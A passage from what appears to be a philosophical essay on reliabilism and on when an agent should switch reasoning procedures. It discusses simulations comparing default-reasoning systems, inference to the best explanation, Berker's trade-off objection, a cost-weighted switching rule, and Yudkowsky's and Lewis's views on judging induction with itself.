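3. It worked out which of the 464 statements each system licensed from those premises, and attached a bound to each. For System O the bound was the probability of the weakest premise used, and for the others it was System P's bound.
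4. It scored each bound against the true probability.

Thorn and Schurz ran this 1,000 times for each combination of the number of premises and their minimum probability.

Two scores did most of the work in the original comparison. If r is the bound and p the true probability, then

guessing score = 1/3 − |r − p|,

price score = r if r is at most p, and p − r if r is higher than p.

The average distance between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so a method that guesses at random in a world of random probabilities averages zero on the guessing score. The price score is named after the American game show *The Price Is Right*, whose contestants try to guess a price as closely as they can without going over it. A bound of 90% when the truth is 95% gets 0.28 on the guessing score and 0.9 on the price score. A bound of 90% on "penguins normally fly", when the truth is 5%, gets −0.52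 and −0.85.

Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that each score has an odd consequence. If the true value is 95%, a bound of 60% is correct and informative, but its guessing score is slightly below zero. A bound of 96% is more informative and almost correct, but its price score is slightly below zero.

The conclusions that System QC added to System Z had a negative total on both scores, for every number of premises and every minimum probability. An agent using QC could therefore do better just by switching to Z. Schurz and Thorn judged the conclusions that System Z added to System P good enough overall to recommend.

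An agent that cared only about the share of true conclusions would rank the systems differently. In their entropy study, Thorn and Schurz counted the conclusions drawn from three premises, each with a probability of at least 90%. In worlds about as disorderly as those of the original simulations, System O yielded about 3.1 conclusions per run. Nearly all of these must have been the premises themselves, because their bounds matched the true probabilities almost exactly. System P added 0.2 conclusions per run. System Z added another 23.2, of which 16.0 had bounds that were too high, and System QC added a further 20.9, of which 20.2 had bounds that were too high. This kind of error is impossible in Systems O and P, so their reliability is 100%. Reliability is about 40% for Z and about 24% for QC, counting the conclusions each shares with the weaker systems.

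The simple switching rule would therefore never move an agent from System P to System Z. It would also treat P and O as equal, although P yields slightly more. Z ranks higher only if the agent gives credit for near misses and for yielding more. Thorn and Schurz defend giving credit for near misses with the example of an oracle that always overestimates probabilities by 0.0001. All its answers are wrong, but they are still useful. System Z is much less accurate, since the bounds it added in these worlds were off by 0.14 on average. An agent that cannot tolerate bounds that are too high should stay with System P.

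### Scoring conclusions by the bets they support

Thorn and Schurz later worried that their scores had been too harsh on false and uninformative conclusions, and so on System QC. They therefore tried scoring a conclusion by how much money an agent would make by acting on it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a brown bird turns out to fly, and the seller refunds the price if the bird isn't brown. An agent that accepts a bound of r buys the ticket at any price below r. If the price s is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's expected profit on a ticket it buys for a brown bird is p − s. Averaging over all possible prices, and writing q for the share of cases that the conclusion is about, gives

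betting score = q × (p² − (p − r)²) / 2.

The score is highest when the bound is exactly right. A bound that is somewhat too high still earns money, and it loses money only when it is more than twice the true probability.

On the betting score, Systems Z and QC did far better than O and P, and QC tended to do better than Z when the premises could have fairly low probabilities. Thorn and Schurz compared the average score of QC's extra conclusions with the averages for three methods that ignored the premises. One method gave all 464 statements a bound of 1/2, and another gave them 10/29, their average probability. The most refined gave 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on how many features the statement predicted. All three earned more per conclusion than QC's extra conclusions but less than Z's. Thorn and Schurz concluded that QC's extra conclusions earned money only because the betting score rewards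 almost any definite claim.

This comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the three methods covered all 464 statements, whereas QC's extra conclusions often concern exceptional cases. Such cases are likely to be rare, and if they are, every method gains little on them. A stricter test would score the guesses on only the statements that QC adds. Even so, an agent that can choose which conclusions to accept has no reason to accept all of QC's just because QC's total is higher. Thorn and Schurz thought that any system with better betting scores than Z would probably be only a little stronger than Z.

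### More and less orderly worlds

The original method of generating worlds rarely produced very orderly ones. In their entropy study, Thorn and Schurz therefore controlled how orderly each world was. Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the sixteen kinds of case. If p1 to p16 are their probabilities, then

entropy = −(p1 log2 p1 + ... + p16 log2 p16).

The entropy is 4 if all sixteen kinds are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. A strict law such as "every penguin is a bird" rules out four of the sixteen, and if the other twelve are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.6. If the four features form two pairs and the features in each pair always occur together, only four kinds remain and the entropy is at most 2. The worlds in the original simulations had an average entropy of 2.88.

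For each run, the computer generated worlds until one had the required entropy. It made 1,000 runs at each of seven entropy levels. The table gives the averages per run for the conclusions that System Z added to System P.

| Entropy | Conclusions added | Bounds too high | Guessing score | Price score | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.37 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 4.44 | 3.7 | 1.29 |
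| 2.5 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | 38.5 | 27.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 29.8 | −0.7 | −4.0 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 31.4 | −2.5 | −6.4 | 3.68 |

In moderately disorderly worlds, System Z does better than System P on all three scores. In very orderly worlds, P does better on the guessing and price scores, but Z's lead on the betting score is at its largest. The conclusions of O and P had positive scores at every entropy level. The conclusions that QC adds had negative scores, except at an entropy of 3.5, where their betting score was indistinguishable from zero.

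The split arises because subclasses in an orderly world vary greatly in size. If 95% of birds fly and half of all birds are brown, most brown birds must fly. If only one bird in a thousand is brown, we can infer almost nothing about brown birds from the figure for all birds. Thorn and Schurz estimate that about half of Z's inferences of this kind go wrong when the entropy is around 1. But the failures are mostly about rare things, and an agent that hardly ever meets a brown bird will rarely lose a bet about one. The betting score thus has a built-in problem distribution that weights each question by how common its subject is. That suits an agent that takes cases as they come, but not one whose users mainly ask about rare cases because they already know the answers to the common ones.

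Thorn and Schurz regard entropies below 2 as unrealistically low. That may be true of most sets of four features, but an agent's features can be closely linked. If the transport program's four features were readings from four sensors on the same road, they would nearly always agree, and the entropy could be close to 1.

### Passing defaults on to exceptions

System Z doesn't support any conclusion about whether penguins have wings. This seems too cautious, because being unable to fly is a poor reason to doubt that a bird has wings. Thorn and colleagues argue that this caution would also block many everyday inferences. Suppose an agent knows only that a certain kind of bird makes up a small share of all birds. Birds are then normally not of that kind, so the kind counts as exceptional, and the agent can't infer that birds of this kind fly, even though rarity alone is no reason to doubt it.

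They tested a system called MinC that passes defaults on even to exceptional classes. It gives each rule a penalty and ranks a possible case by the total penalty for the rules that case breaks. A penguin without wings ranks as more exceptional than a penguin with wings because it breaks one more rule. Under MinC, one can therefore conclude that penguins normally have wings, but not that they normally fly.

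Thorn and colleagues made 5,000 runs with four premises at each of six minimum probabilities. With premises at least 90% probable, MinC licensed 139,197 conclusions, including nearly all of the 133,602 that Z licensed. The 5,631 conclusions that only MinC licensed averaged 0.003 on the guessing score, about as good as guessing at random, and their bounds were too high about 97% of the time. Their average score was higher when the premises were at least 50% probable (0.082) or at least 99% probable (0.152). Thorn and colleagues call MinC a promising way to go beyond System Z. That seems generous for premises around 90% probable, at least if the agent trusts the bounds.

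The errors may come more from the bounds than from the inferences. The formula for the bounds is valid for System P, and the researchers applied it to the other systems as a reasonable assumption. Thorn and Schurz suggest that lowering Z's bounds would make them more accurate. "Penguins normally have wings, in at least 70% of cases" could then be a good conclusion even where a claim of 90% is a bad one. The simulations therefore rank each system together with a method of setting bounds, and a different method could change the order.

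The simulated worlds may also underestimate MinC. Real penguins have wings because they descend from winged ancestors, as flying birds do. A simulated world is made from fifteen independent random numbers and has nothing like common descent, so an exceptional class has no particular tendency to resemble the rest of its group. MinC might therefore work considerably better than these figures suggest for an agent that reasons about animals, though perhaps not for one that reasons about unrelated features.

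### Inference to the best explanation

Researchers have also used simulations to test inference to the best explanation, in which one concludes that the best explanation of the evidence is true. Its usual rival is Bayesian conditionalization. The philosopher Igor Douven has defended a rule that combines the two by updating as a Bayesian would but giving some extra probability to the best explanation.

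A coin example shows when this bonus helps. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed, two-tailed and fair coins, and a coin drawn from it lands heads. Conditionalization gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. Someone who gives a bonus to the best explanation might raise this to 0.8. The squared error then falls from 0.11 to 0.04 if the coin is two-headed, but rises from 0.44 to 0.64 if it is fair. Over many coins that land heads, the average error is 0.22 with conditionalization and 0.24 with the bonus, so the bonus reduces accuracy. But if fewer than about 27% of the coins are fair, the rest are split equally between two-headed and two-tailed, and both people still assume equal numbers of all three, the bonus gives the lower average error because it happens to correct their shared mistake about the bag.

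This fits Beddor's result, which favours conditionalizing only for people who start from the right degrees of belief and learn only truths. Uncertain evidence may be false, so his result doesn't cover it. The usual Bayesian method for such evidence is Jeffrey conditionalization, which averages the results of conditionalizing on each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome is. Someone who is 70% sure that the coin landed heads gives a probability of 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.47, to its being two-headed. Dellsén and Trpin report in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence* that, in 2019 simulations by Borut Trpin and Max Pellert, adding Douven's bonus to this method generally led to more accurate probabilities in a number of situations.

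Dellsén and Trpin tested three rules for people who accept a hypothesis instead of assigning it a probability. In their example, someone hears a thud and finds the bins knocked over, which suggests a raccoon. She may also have heard a car door slam, which would suggest a person. Under the basic rule, she uses all the evidence and concludes that a person did it. Under the filtered rule, she ignores the uncertain evidence and concludes that a raccoon did it. Under the robust rule, she accepts only what follows from the best explanation no matter how much of the uncertain evidence she includes, so she concludes only that some animal, human or not, did it.

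In the simulations, an agent estimated a coin's bias from flips that it sometimes misread. Its confidence was accurate, so it correctly read 90% of the flips it was 90% sure of. It treated flips above a confidence threshold as certain and the rest as uncertain. Its best explanation was the bias closest to the share of heads it had recorded. A false conclusion earned a penalty, and a true one earned a reward proportional to the number of false hypotheses it ruled out. Suppose the coin can only be two-headed, two-tailed or fair, and is in fact two-headed. The agent's certain flips are all heads, but it misread three uncertain ones as tails. Using the basic rule, it concludes "fair" and scores −1. Using the filtered rule, it concludes "two-headed" and scores 1. Using the robust rule, it concludes "two-headed or fair" and scores 1/2.

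Dellsén and Trpin tried 780 combinations of settings, with 1,000 rounds for each possible coin. With ten flips, seven possible biases and equal rewards and penalties, the robust rule did best. With only three possible biases, the basic and filtered rules often beat it. They also did at least as well as the robust rule with 100 flips, three possible biases and no penalty for errors. The robust rule was clearly best with ten flips, eleven possible biases, a penalty of 10 and no reward for being right.

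That last win follows from the rules themselves, because the robust rule can never do worse than the basic and filtered rules when only errors count. Its conclusion always allows for the hypotheses they would choose, so it is true whenever either of theirs is. By the same standard, a rule that always concluded "the coin has one of the eleven biases" would get a perfect score. The results with equal rewards and penalties are more informative, because there the robust rule had to avoid enough errors to make up for its vaguer answers.

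Dellsén and Trpin left a comparison with Bayesian updating for later work. They suggest that a Bayesian could be included by accepting whichever claim has the highest expected score. If her probabilities were correct, no rule using the same evidence could score higher on average. The simpler rules are of interest for agents that lack correct probabilities or the resources to compute them. Dellsén and Trpin conclude that there may be no single best rule for uncertain evidence, and that the choice should depend on the situation.

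### Using a ranking without knowing the environment

An agent can use some of these results without knowing much about its environment. The guarantees of Systems O and P are theorems, so they hold in every possible world where the premises hold. QC's extra conclusions did so badly, across such a wide range of worlds, that an agent whose premises are only highly probable should probably avoid them. Choosing between P and Z is harder, because it depends on how orderly the environment is and how much the agent loses from a wrong or missing answer.

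Thorn and Schurz concede that someone who knew how they generated their worlds could use full probability theory to reach more accurate conclusions than System Z does. So the agents that can be surest the simulations apply to them have the least need for Z. Thorn and Schurz recommend Z for agents that know much less, because it gave reasonable results across many levels of entropy. That is a good reason to prefer it to a system that works at only one level. But all the worlds came from the same kind of random draw, so the results at different entropy levels don't show how Z performs in worlds with a different structure, such as one in which related species share ancestors.

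The agent could measure its own environment. The transport program could use its log to count how often each combination of four features occurs and calculate the entropy. But with enough days in the log, it could estimate the probabilities directly from those counts and wouldn't need default rules. System Z is useful when there are too many combinations to count. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and a log of 1,000 days covers very few of them. The program could check Z's conclusions about common combinations and assume that its conclusions about rare ones are equally good. The entropy study gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because Z's inferences from a class to a subclass went wrong mostly when the subclass was rare.

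## Whether greater reliability is a reason to switch

An agent that knows Q is right more often than P over the problems it will face still has to decide whether to run Q. The simple case for switching is that Q serves the agent's aims better. Suppose the agent wants true beliefs and wants to avoid false ones, P is right on 80% of its questions and Q on 90%, and both answer the same questions using the same resources. Over 1,000 questions, an agent that keeps P ends up with about 100 more false beliefs than if it had switched to Q, and gets nothing in return.

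Philosophers who disagree about much else in epistemology accept that truth is the aim. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) collects statements of this aim from both externalists and internalists, though he opposes building a theory of justification on it. One is from BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman to attack views like Goldman's but still wrote that justification would be of doubtful worth if it did not make true beliefs substantially more likely.

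An agent that doesn't value truth for its own sake may still have a reason to switch. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued that anyone who wants to achieve their goals, whatever those are, has a practical reason to favour a cognitive system that is good at producing truths. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why no true Reliabilist should endorse Reliabilism*, doubt this, because flattering illusions about themselves can protect people from depression and help them cope. That exception probably matters little for the transport program, because it doesn't get depressed.

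### True beliefs bought with a false one

Berker's main objection uses a case that goes back to the American philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist needs a research grant, but the only organization that might fund her funds only people who believe in God, and she is too bad a liar to pretend. If she could bring herself to believe, her research would give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones. Most people would agree that believing in God for this reason is unjustified. Yet if the aim is to have many true beliefs and few false ones, adopting this one false belief seems to serve it.

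Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets benefits to some people outweigh harm to another. Berker makes a parallel complaint about theories that judge beliefs by how well they promote truth. In his view, whether a belief is justified never depends on whether it helps the believer reach the truth about other propositions.

Reliabilists can handle the scientist's case because they judge a belief by how it was formed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, apply this to another of Berker's examples. John Doe is six months from proving a mathematical hypothesis, but his doctors expect an illness to kill him within two months. His stubborn belief that he will recover raises his chances of living long enough to finish. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that stubbornly going against medical advice is an unreliable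 way to form beliefs, so John's belief is unjustified whatever its effects.

Berker anticipated this reply and asked what would follow if such cases were so common that the habit of clinging to hope produced many true beliefs overall. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn answer that only the beliefs a process produces directly count towards its reliability. When someone spots a book on a shelf and reads it, what she learns from the book doesn't make her eyesight more reliable. Berker finds this restriction arbitrary for anyone who starts from the goal of truth.

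Berker also constructed a case in which the trade-off is among the beliefs a process directly produces. Whenever a person considers whether a number is prime, he concludes that it isn't. He would be right about 75% of the numbers from 1 to 100 and about 92% of those up to a million, and the share approaches 100% as the range grows. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that he is justified in believing that 7 is not prime, which Berker thinks is absurd.

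Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept the implication, provided that the process deals only with primes and is equally likely to be applied to any number. They point out that justified beliefs can be false and that very simple methods can be reliable. If the person also knew that 7 is divisible only by itself and 1, that knowledge would defeat his justification. In *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?*, Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij add that the verdict sounds absurd only because nobody is as likely to wonder about 73,046,482,192,753 as about 53.

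The assumption cannot be true, because no probability distribution makes all the natural numbers equally likely. If someone considers only the numbers from 1 to 20, each equally often, the process is right 60% of the time.

### The reliabilist's dilemma

In ethics, a side-constraint rules out certain acts even when they would have the best results. For example, many people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to get organs that would save five others. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij argue that reliabilism contains a similar constraint on belief. A guess at one proposition would be unjustified even if it led someone to a large number of truths.

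They conclude that the trade-off objection uses "consequentialism" in two senses. In the first, a consequentialist theory has no side-constraints, and so allows objectionable trade-offs. Reliabilism is consequentialist only in the second sense, that it makes justification depend on how good a process's results are, and a theory can do that without allowing the trade-offs.

In their 2020 paper, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn turn this defence into an argument against reliabilism:

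1. A belief is justified only if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs.
2. People should not hold unjustified beliefs.
3. So people should not hold unreliably formed beliefs, even when doing so would lead to more true belief.
4. True belief is good and we should promote it, and justification is valuable only as a means to it.
5. Sometimes an unreliable process is the best way to promote true belief.
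6. So in those cases, the value that makes justification worth having favours a belief that reliabilism rules out.

They support the fifth step with the example of beliefs about climate change. They argue that most people on both sides probably believe what suits their political group. This process can't be reliable in general, because different groups believe conflicting things. But research on science communication suggests that people who deny climate change may accept the truth from an expert their own side trusts, and this may be the only practical way to persuade them. A reliabilist who wants more true belief in society would then be recommending a way of forming beliefs that she thinks people shouldn't use.

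She could keep the constraint, but she would then be pursuing justification at the expense of truth, which was supposed to give justification its value. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn call this a kind of fetishism. Or she could drop the constraint, but that means giving up reliabilism too. They recommend doing so and adopting "epistemic utilitarianism", the view that people should form beliefs in whatever way promotes true belief across the whole community.

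One could deny the fourth step and hold that reliable belief is valuable in itself because it puts us in contact with reality. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply that a reliably formed but false belief provides no such contact. If reliably formed true belief is what's valuable, forming an unreliable belief now could still lead to more of it later. This reply assumes that we should maximize whatever is valuable. Someone can value keeping her promises without being willing to break one to keep five others, and a reliabilist could take the same attitude to forming beliefs properly.

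### What the dilemma means for choosing a procedure

The side-constraint applies to forming beliefs, and overwriting P with Q is not forming a belief. The agent can install Q without believing anything it takes to be false, so the constraint doesn't prohibit the switch.

But the constraint gives it no reason to switch either. If a process has to be right 75% of the time for its beliefs to be justified, then P, at 80%, and Q, at 90%, both pass. Goldman's theory implies that Q's beliefs would be better justified, but not that the agent should acquire them. The reason to switch comes from the idea that true belief is good and worth promoting, so Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn's argument does affect the choice of a procedure. An agent that switches for the sake of true beliefs should count all the true and false beliefs that its choice leads to, but the simple switching rule counts only the procedure's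 own answers.

A less reliable procedure can become the more reliable one if using it improves the program's data. Suppose Q is right on 92% of questions about traffic and P on 90%, but P also lists the streets where it makes the most mistakes, and engineers use the list to decide where to put new sensors. After a year, the program might be right 97% of the time with P because its data have improved, but still 92% with Q. The simple rule favours Q because it compares both procedures on the same D, although the choice between them changes what D will be.

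Other people's beliefs may matter too. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn discuss the philosopher Julia Driver's example of Conrad, whose beliefs are nearly all false and whose arguments are so bad that everyone who hears them comes to believe the opposite. They agree that Conrad is doing badly as a thinker, but say an epistemic utilitarian would tell him to carry on if every alternative left his community with far fewer true beliefs. Similarly, a slightly less accurate version of the transport program could produce more true beliefs overall if its thousands of users understood it better.

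An agent that counts every consequence might even have reason to install a procedure that gives it a useful false belief like John Doe's. Such cases should be rare for a program. The scientist has to believe in God because she can't lie, and John has to believe he will recover because his body responds to the belief. A program can usually act as if something were true without storing it as a belief, which is also safer because later inferences may use a stored falsehood as a premise.

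### Truetemp and the unlabelled file

The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case much like that of Norman, the clairvoyant, in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp, and it gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, has no idea why, and doesn't check. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though he is right. If reliability isn't enough to make Truetemp's beliefs knowledge, it may not be enough to make installing Q reasonable either.

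Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn address a related worry about John Doe's cousin Jane, who has the same illness. She has a 90% chance of recovering if she believes she will and a 10% chance if she doesn't, but she doesn't know that her belief makes a difference. They compare her to a judge whose belief that a defendant will be sentenced tends to be true because he does the sentencing. A process that dealt only with such beliefs would be reliable, and its beliefs would be justified. They say that any remaining worry about Jane's ignorance of her role is an objection to externalism, not to the idea that we should promote true belief. That is a fair defence of their theory, but an agent making a choice can't set the worry aside, because it can act only on what it has reason to believe.

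A procedure serves an agent well if it gives the agent true beliefs. Whether the agent is entitled to install the procedure is a separate question, which depends on whether the agent's evidence supports expecting to be better off with it. Truetemp is well served by his procedure, but he didn't choose it, so the question of entitlement doesn't arise for him.

Suppose, by contrast, that an agent finds 100 unlabelled reasoners on its disk. One is right 99% of the time and the rest are right 40% of the time, while P is right 80% of the time. If the agent knows these figures but not which file is which, a random pick has an expected reliability of about 41%. An agent that picks at random and happens to get the good one benefits from a reckless choice. Conversely, an agent that installs Q after careful tests is entitled to switch, even if the city then rebuilds its tram lines in a way that ruins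 Q's predictions.

An agent that knows Q is more reliable has the reason that Truetemp lacks, so his case doesn't count against switching. But the agent could end up in his position later if overwriting P also deletes the record of why it chose Q. Its beliefs could still be justified on Goldman's account, which allows for forgotten evidence. The agent should still keep the record, because if Q started to produce strange answers, it would need to know how Q had performed before, and on which problems.

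### Rare errors that matter a great deal

The proportion of true answers also leaves out how bad the false ones are. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that an error can be too rare to affect an algorithm's success rate but so serious that we should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable. Durán responds to this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrating it with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record but identifies the wrong person as a criminal suspect.

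Durán also discusses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included modules that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number for its horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

His defence, which builds on his computational reliabilism, is to ask what caused a serious error before withdrawing trust:

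- The error may have been a random fault. Durán proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people began wearing masks and face-recognition programs struggled. Users can then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- The grounds for trust may have been wrong. One neural network supposedly identified criminals from photographs with about 95% accuracy, but it had no connection to any theory of crime. Users should then replace those grounds with better ones.
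- Something relevant may have been missing. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug misuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán wants experts to debate such results and override earlier judgments of reliability where necessary.

He concedes that these conditions probably won't cover every case. He also worries that if a single serious error were enough to make an algorithm unreliable, we would be asking for more than any theory of knowledge can provide.

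This defence gives only limited help to an agent choosing between P and Q, because it mainly concerns whether to keep trusting an algorithm after something has gone wrong. The rerun test is also limited, because many programs always give the same output for the same input. Rerunning them can expose a hardware fault but will reproduce any error in the code. The Ariane failure came at least partly from choosing the wrong D, since the software had been reliable on Ariane 4's flights.

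Humphreys's point nevertheless counts against the simple switching rule, which treats all errors alike. The agent can't just declare both procedures unreliable, because it has to use some procedure. It needs to compare how often each makes serious errors and how much harm those errors do. Suppose that on 1,000 questions P gets 950 right and makes 50 minor errors, while Q gets 990 right and makes nine minor errors and one grave one. If a true answer scores 1, a minor error −1 and the grave error −g, then P scores 950 − 50 = 900 and Q scores 990 − 9 − g = 981 − g. Q is the better choice only if g is less than 81. If the grave error is advising a driver to cross a collapsed bridge, the agent should keep P, even though P makes five times as many errors.

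### Important questions and slow answers

Some true answers are also more valuable than others. Hardly anyone has reason to learn the phone number of the 323rd person in an old phone book for Wichita, Kansas, to use Berker's example. Alston and Goldman therefore limit the goal of true belief to matters that interest us or are important to us.

The prime-number case shows how badly the simple rule can go wrong without such a limit. Suppose an agent has a test that is right 90% of the time about primes and non-primes alike. For numbers up to a million, always answering "not prime" is right about 92% of the time. An agent following the simple rule would therefore replace the test with a procedure that never finds a prime. If wrong answers do no harm, the test is the better choice as long as a right answer about a prime is worth more than about 1.3 times a right answer about any other number.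 An agent that needs primes for encryption would probably set that ratio far higher.

The simple rule also leaves out the resources needed to run a way of reasoning. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout account for these in their theory of strategic reliabilism, set out in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2004). They hold that good reasoning is the efficient use of limited cognitive resources on significant problems, through strategies that are reliable across a wide range of environments. Such strategies are especially useful to an agent that is unsure which D it will face.

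Suppose P takes one second per question and is right 90% of the time, while Q takes ten seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the agent has 1,000 seconds and at least 1,000 questions, P gives it 900 true answers and 100 false ones, and Q gives it 95 true answers and 5 false ones. If each true answer counts as +1 and each false answer as −1, P scores 800 and Q scores 90. But a slow procedure answers fewer questions only when there are more than it has time for. If only 50 questions arrive in the 1,000 seconds, both procedures can answer all of them, and Q scores 45 while P scores 40.

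### An amended switching rule

These considerations fit into a single rule. Let V(P, D) be the average net value of running P on a problem from D. To find it, the agent adds the value of P's true answers, weighted by importance, subtracts the cost of its errors, weighted by seriousness, and subtracts the cost of running P. Unanswered questions count as 0 unless leaving them unanswered does some harm. The expected gain from switching is then

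G = n × [V(Q, D) − V(P, D)] + E − S.

Here n is the number of problems the agent expects to face before it next reconsiders its procedure. E is the value of any further effects of choosing Q over P, such as better data or better-informed users. S is the one-off cost of switching, including the cost of testing Q. The amended rule is:

Replace P with Q when the agent's evidence supports the expectation that G is greater than 0.

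The rule refers to the agent's evidence because of cases like Truetemp's.

Greater reliability is still a reason to switch under this rule. If both procedures answer every question at the same running cost, all true answers are worth 1 and all errors cost c, then

V(P, D) = R(P, D) − c × (1 − R(P, D)) = (1 + c) × R(P, D) − c,

which rises with reliability. If E and S are also 0, the amended rule recommends Q exactly when the agent's evidence leads it to expect Q to be more reliable. In other cases the reason remains, but other considerations can outweigh it.

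Counting the burden of switching also prevents the endless rewriting that the simple rule allowed when P and Q were almost equally reliable. If Q gives an average of 0.02 more true answers per question, and the burden of switching is equivalent to losing 100 true answers, the agent should switch only if it expects more than 5,000 questions. Reconsidering too often may also reduce accuracy, since a commitment to reliability seems to make people second-guess reliable rules of thumb, as Ahlstrom-Vij notes in *Esoteric Reliabilism*.

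## Judging a candidate with the procedure it would replace

Under the amended rule, an agent should install Q when its evidence supports expecting a gain. But the agent has to use P to work out what its evidence supports, and if P is a poor way of reasoning, the agent may also judge replacements poorly.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky asks why anyone should trust induction, which means predicting what will happen from what has happened so far. The obvious answer, that induction has worked in the past, is itself an inductive argument. He also had in mind an AI considering whether to rewrite the part of its own code that performs induction.

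Yudkowsky answers that the AI should treat this like any other question and use all its present reasoning to answer it. It can look at how well its version of induction has done and on which problems, look for mathematical reasons why it should do well, and ask whether the world seems regular enough for it to work. If its version does badly, the AI should change it and then look again using the improved one. Yudkowsky sees no alternative, because an agent that decided to trust some other program would still be using its own reasoning to decide that. He adds that no argument could persuade a listener that doesn't reason at all, such as a rock.

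Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". The first sentence supports both, but nothing connects the ink to any helium atom. He wants a plausible causal story about how a way of reasoning came to fit the world. For human brains, he points to natural selection, which would have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before. A program could perhaps appeal to the engineers who tested it. Both stories rely on induction, so they can only support confidence that an inductive reasoner already has.

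### The anti-inductor

Yudkowsky himself supplies the hardest case for this answer. He imagines minds that think the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep a rule that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

A numerical example illustrates how stable this position is. An ordinary inductor might use Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to another success after s successes in n trials. An anti-inductor could use the reverse, (n − s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the two make opposite predictions on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each then estimates its own chance of being right next time. Induction does well in a regular world and badly in a contrary one.

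| World | Rule | Past record | Own estimate of being right next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Induction | 90 of 100 | 89% |
| Regular | Anti-induction | 10 of 100 | 89% |
| Contrary | Induction | 10 of 100 | 11% |
| Contrary | Anti-induction | 90 of 100 | 11% |

Both agents keep their rules in the regular world, with equal confidence, and both want to change them in the contrary world. An inductor in the contrary world would rewrite itself as an anti-inductor. It would then see that anti-induction had an excellent record, therefore expect it to fail next time, and rewrite itself back. A more capable inductor could escape this cycle by noticing that the opposite of its simple predictions keeps happening and extrapolating from that pattern. Yudkowsky's own rule is to extrapolate at the simplest and most stable level he can find.

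Self-examination therefore doesn't separate the good rule from the bad one in either world. Yudkowsky's answer is sound advice for an agent whose reasoning is already roughly right, but it doesn't help the anti-inductor. He concedes that "Don't be born with a stupid prior" is unlikely to satisfy philosophers. (A prior is the set of degrees of belief that someone starts from.) An engineer would see the anti-inductor's fault at once, but only because she already reasons by induction.

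### Immodesty

David Lewis made the problem more precise in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He wanted to choose the most accurate method for turning evidence into degrees of belief. Nobody can pick that method directly without already knowing the answers, so the best one can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy. But making the estimate also takes a method, and different methods give different estimates. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. Their rankings can't help a reader who hasn't already decided which magazine to believe.

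Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. An immodest method can still be a bad one. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But a method that isn't immodest has a serious defect, which is that an agent can't keep trusting it. Trusting its estimates would mean switching to the rival they rate as more accurate.

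In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports*, though rigorous about toasters and cars, has rated itself the best consumer magazine 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that publishing a recommendation means putting it forward as a good one, and that they can't do that while calling contrary recommendations better.

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, P will favour itself as long as it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose P gives a credence (degree of belief) of 0.7 to slow traffic tomorrow, while Q would give 0.8 on the same evidence. Judged from a credence of 0.7, the expected losses are

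P: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

Q: 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22.

An agent with credence p expects a report of x to lose p(1 − p) + (x − p)², so it expects every number except its own to do worse. This is also true for Q, whose credence of 0.8 gives Q an expected loss of 0.16 and P an expected loss of 0.17. Over many questions, if expected losses are calculated from P's answers, Q's average loss is higher than P's by the average squared difference between their answers, even if Q is in fact much better.

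Lewis got a stranger result when he applied his test to a family of methods described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the k kinds of thing that might turn up. If an agent has made s observations and s1 of them were of the first kind, the probability that the next thing will be of that kind is

(s1 + λ/k) / (s + λ).

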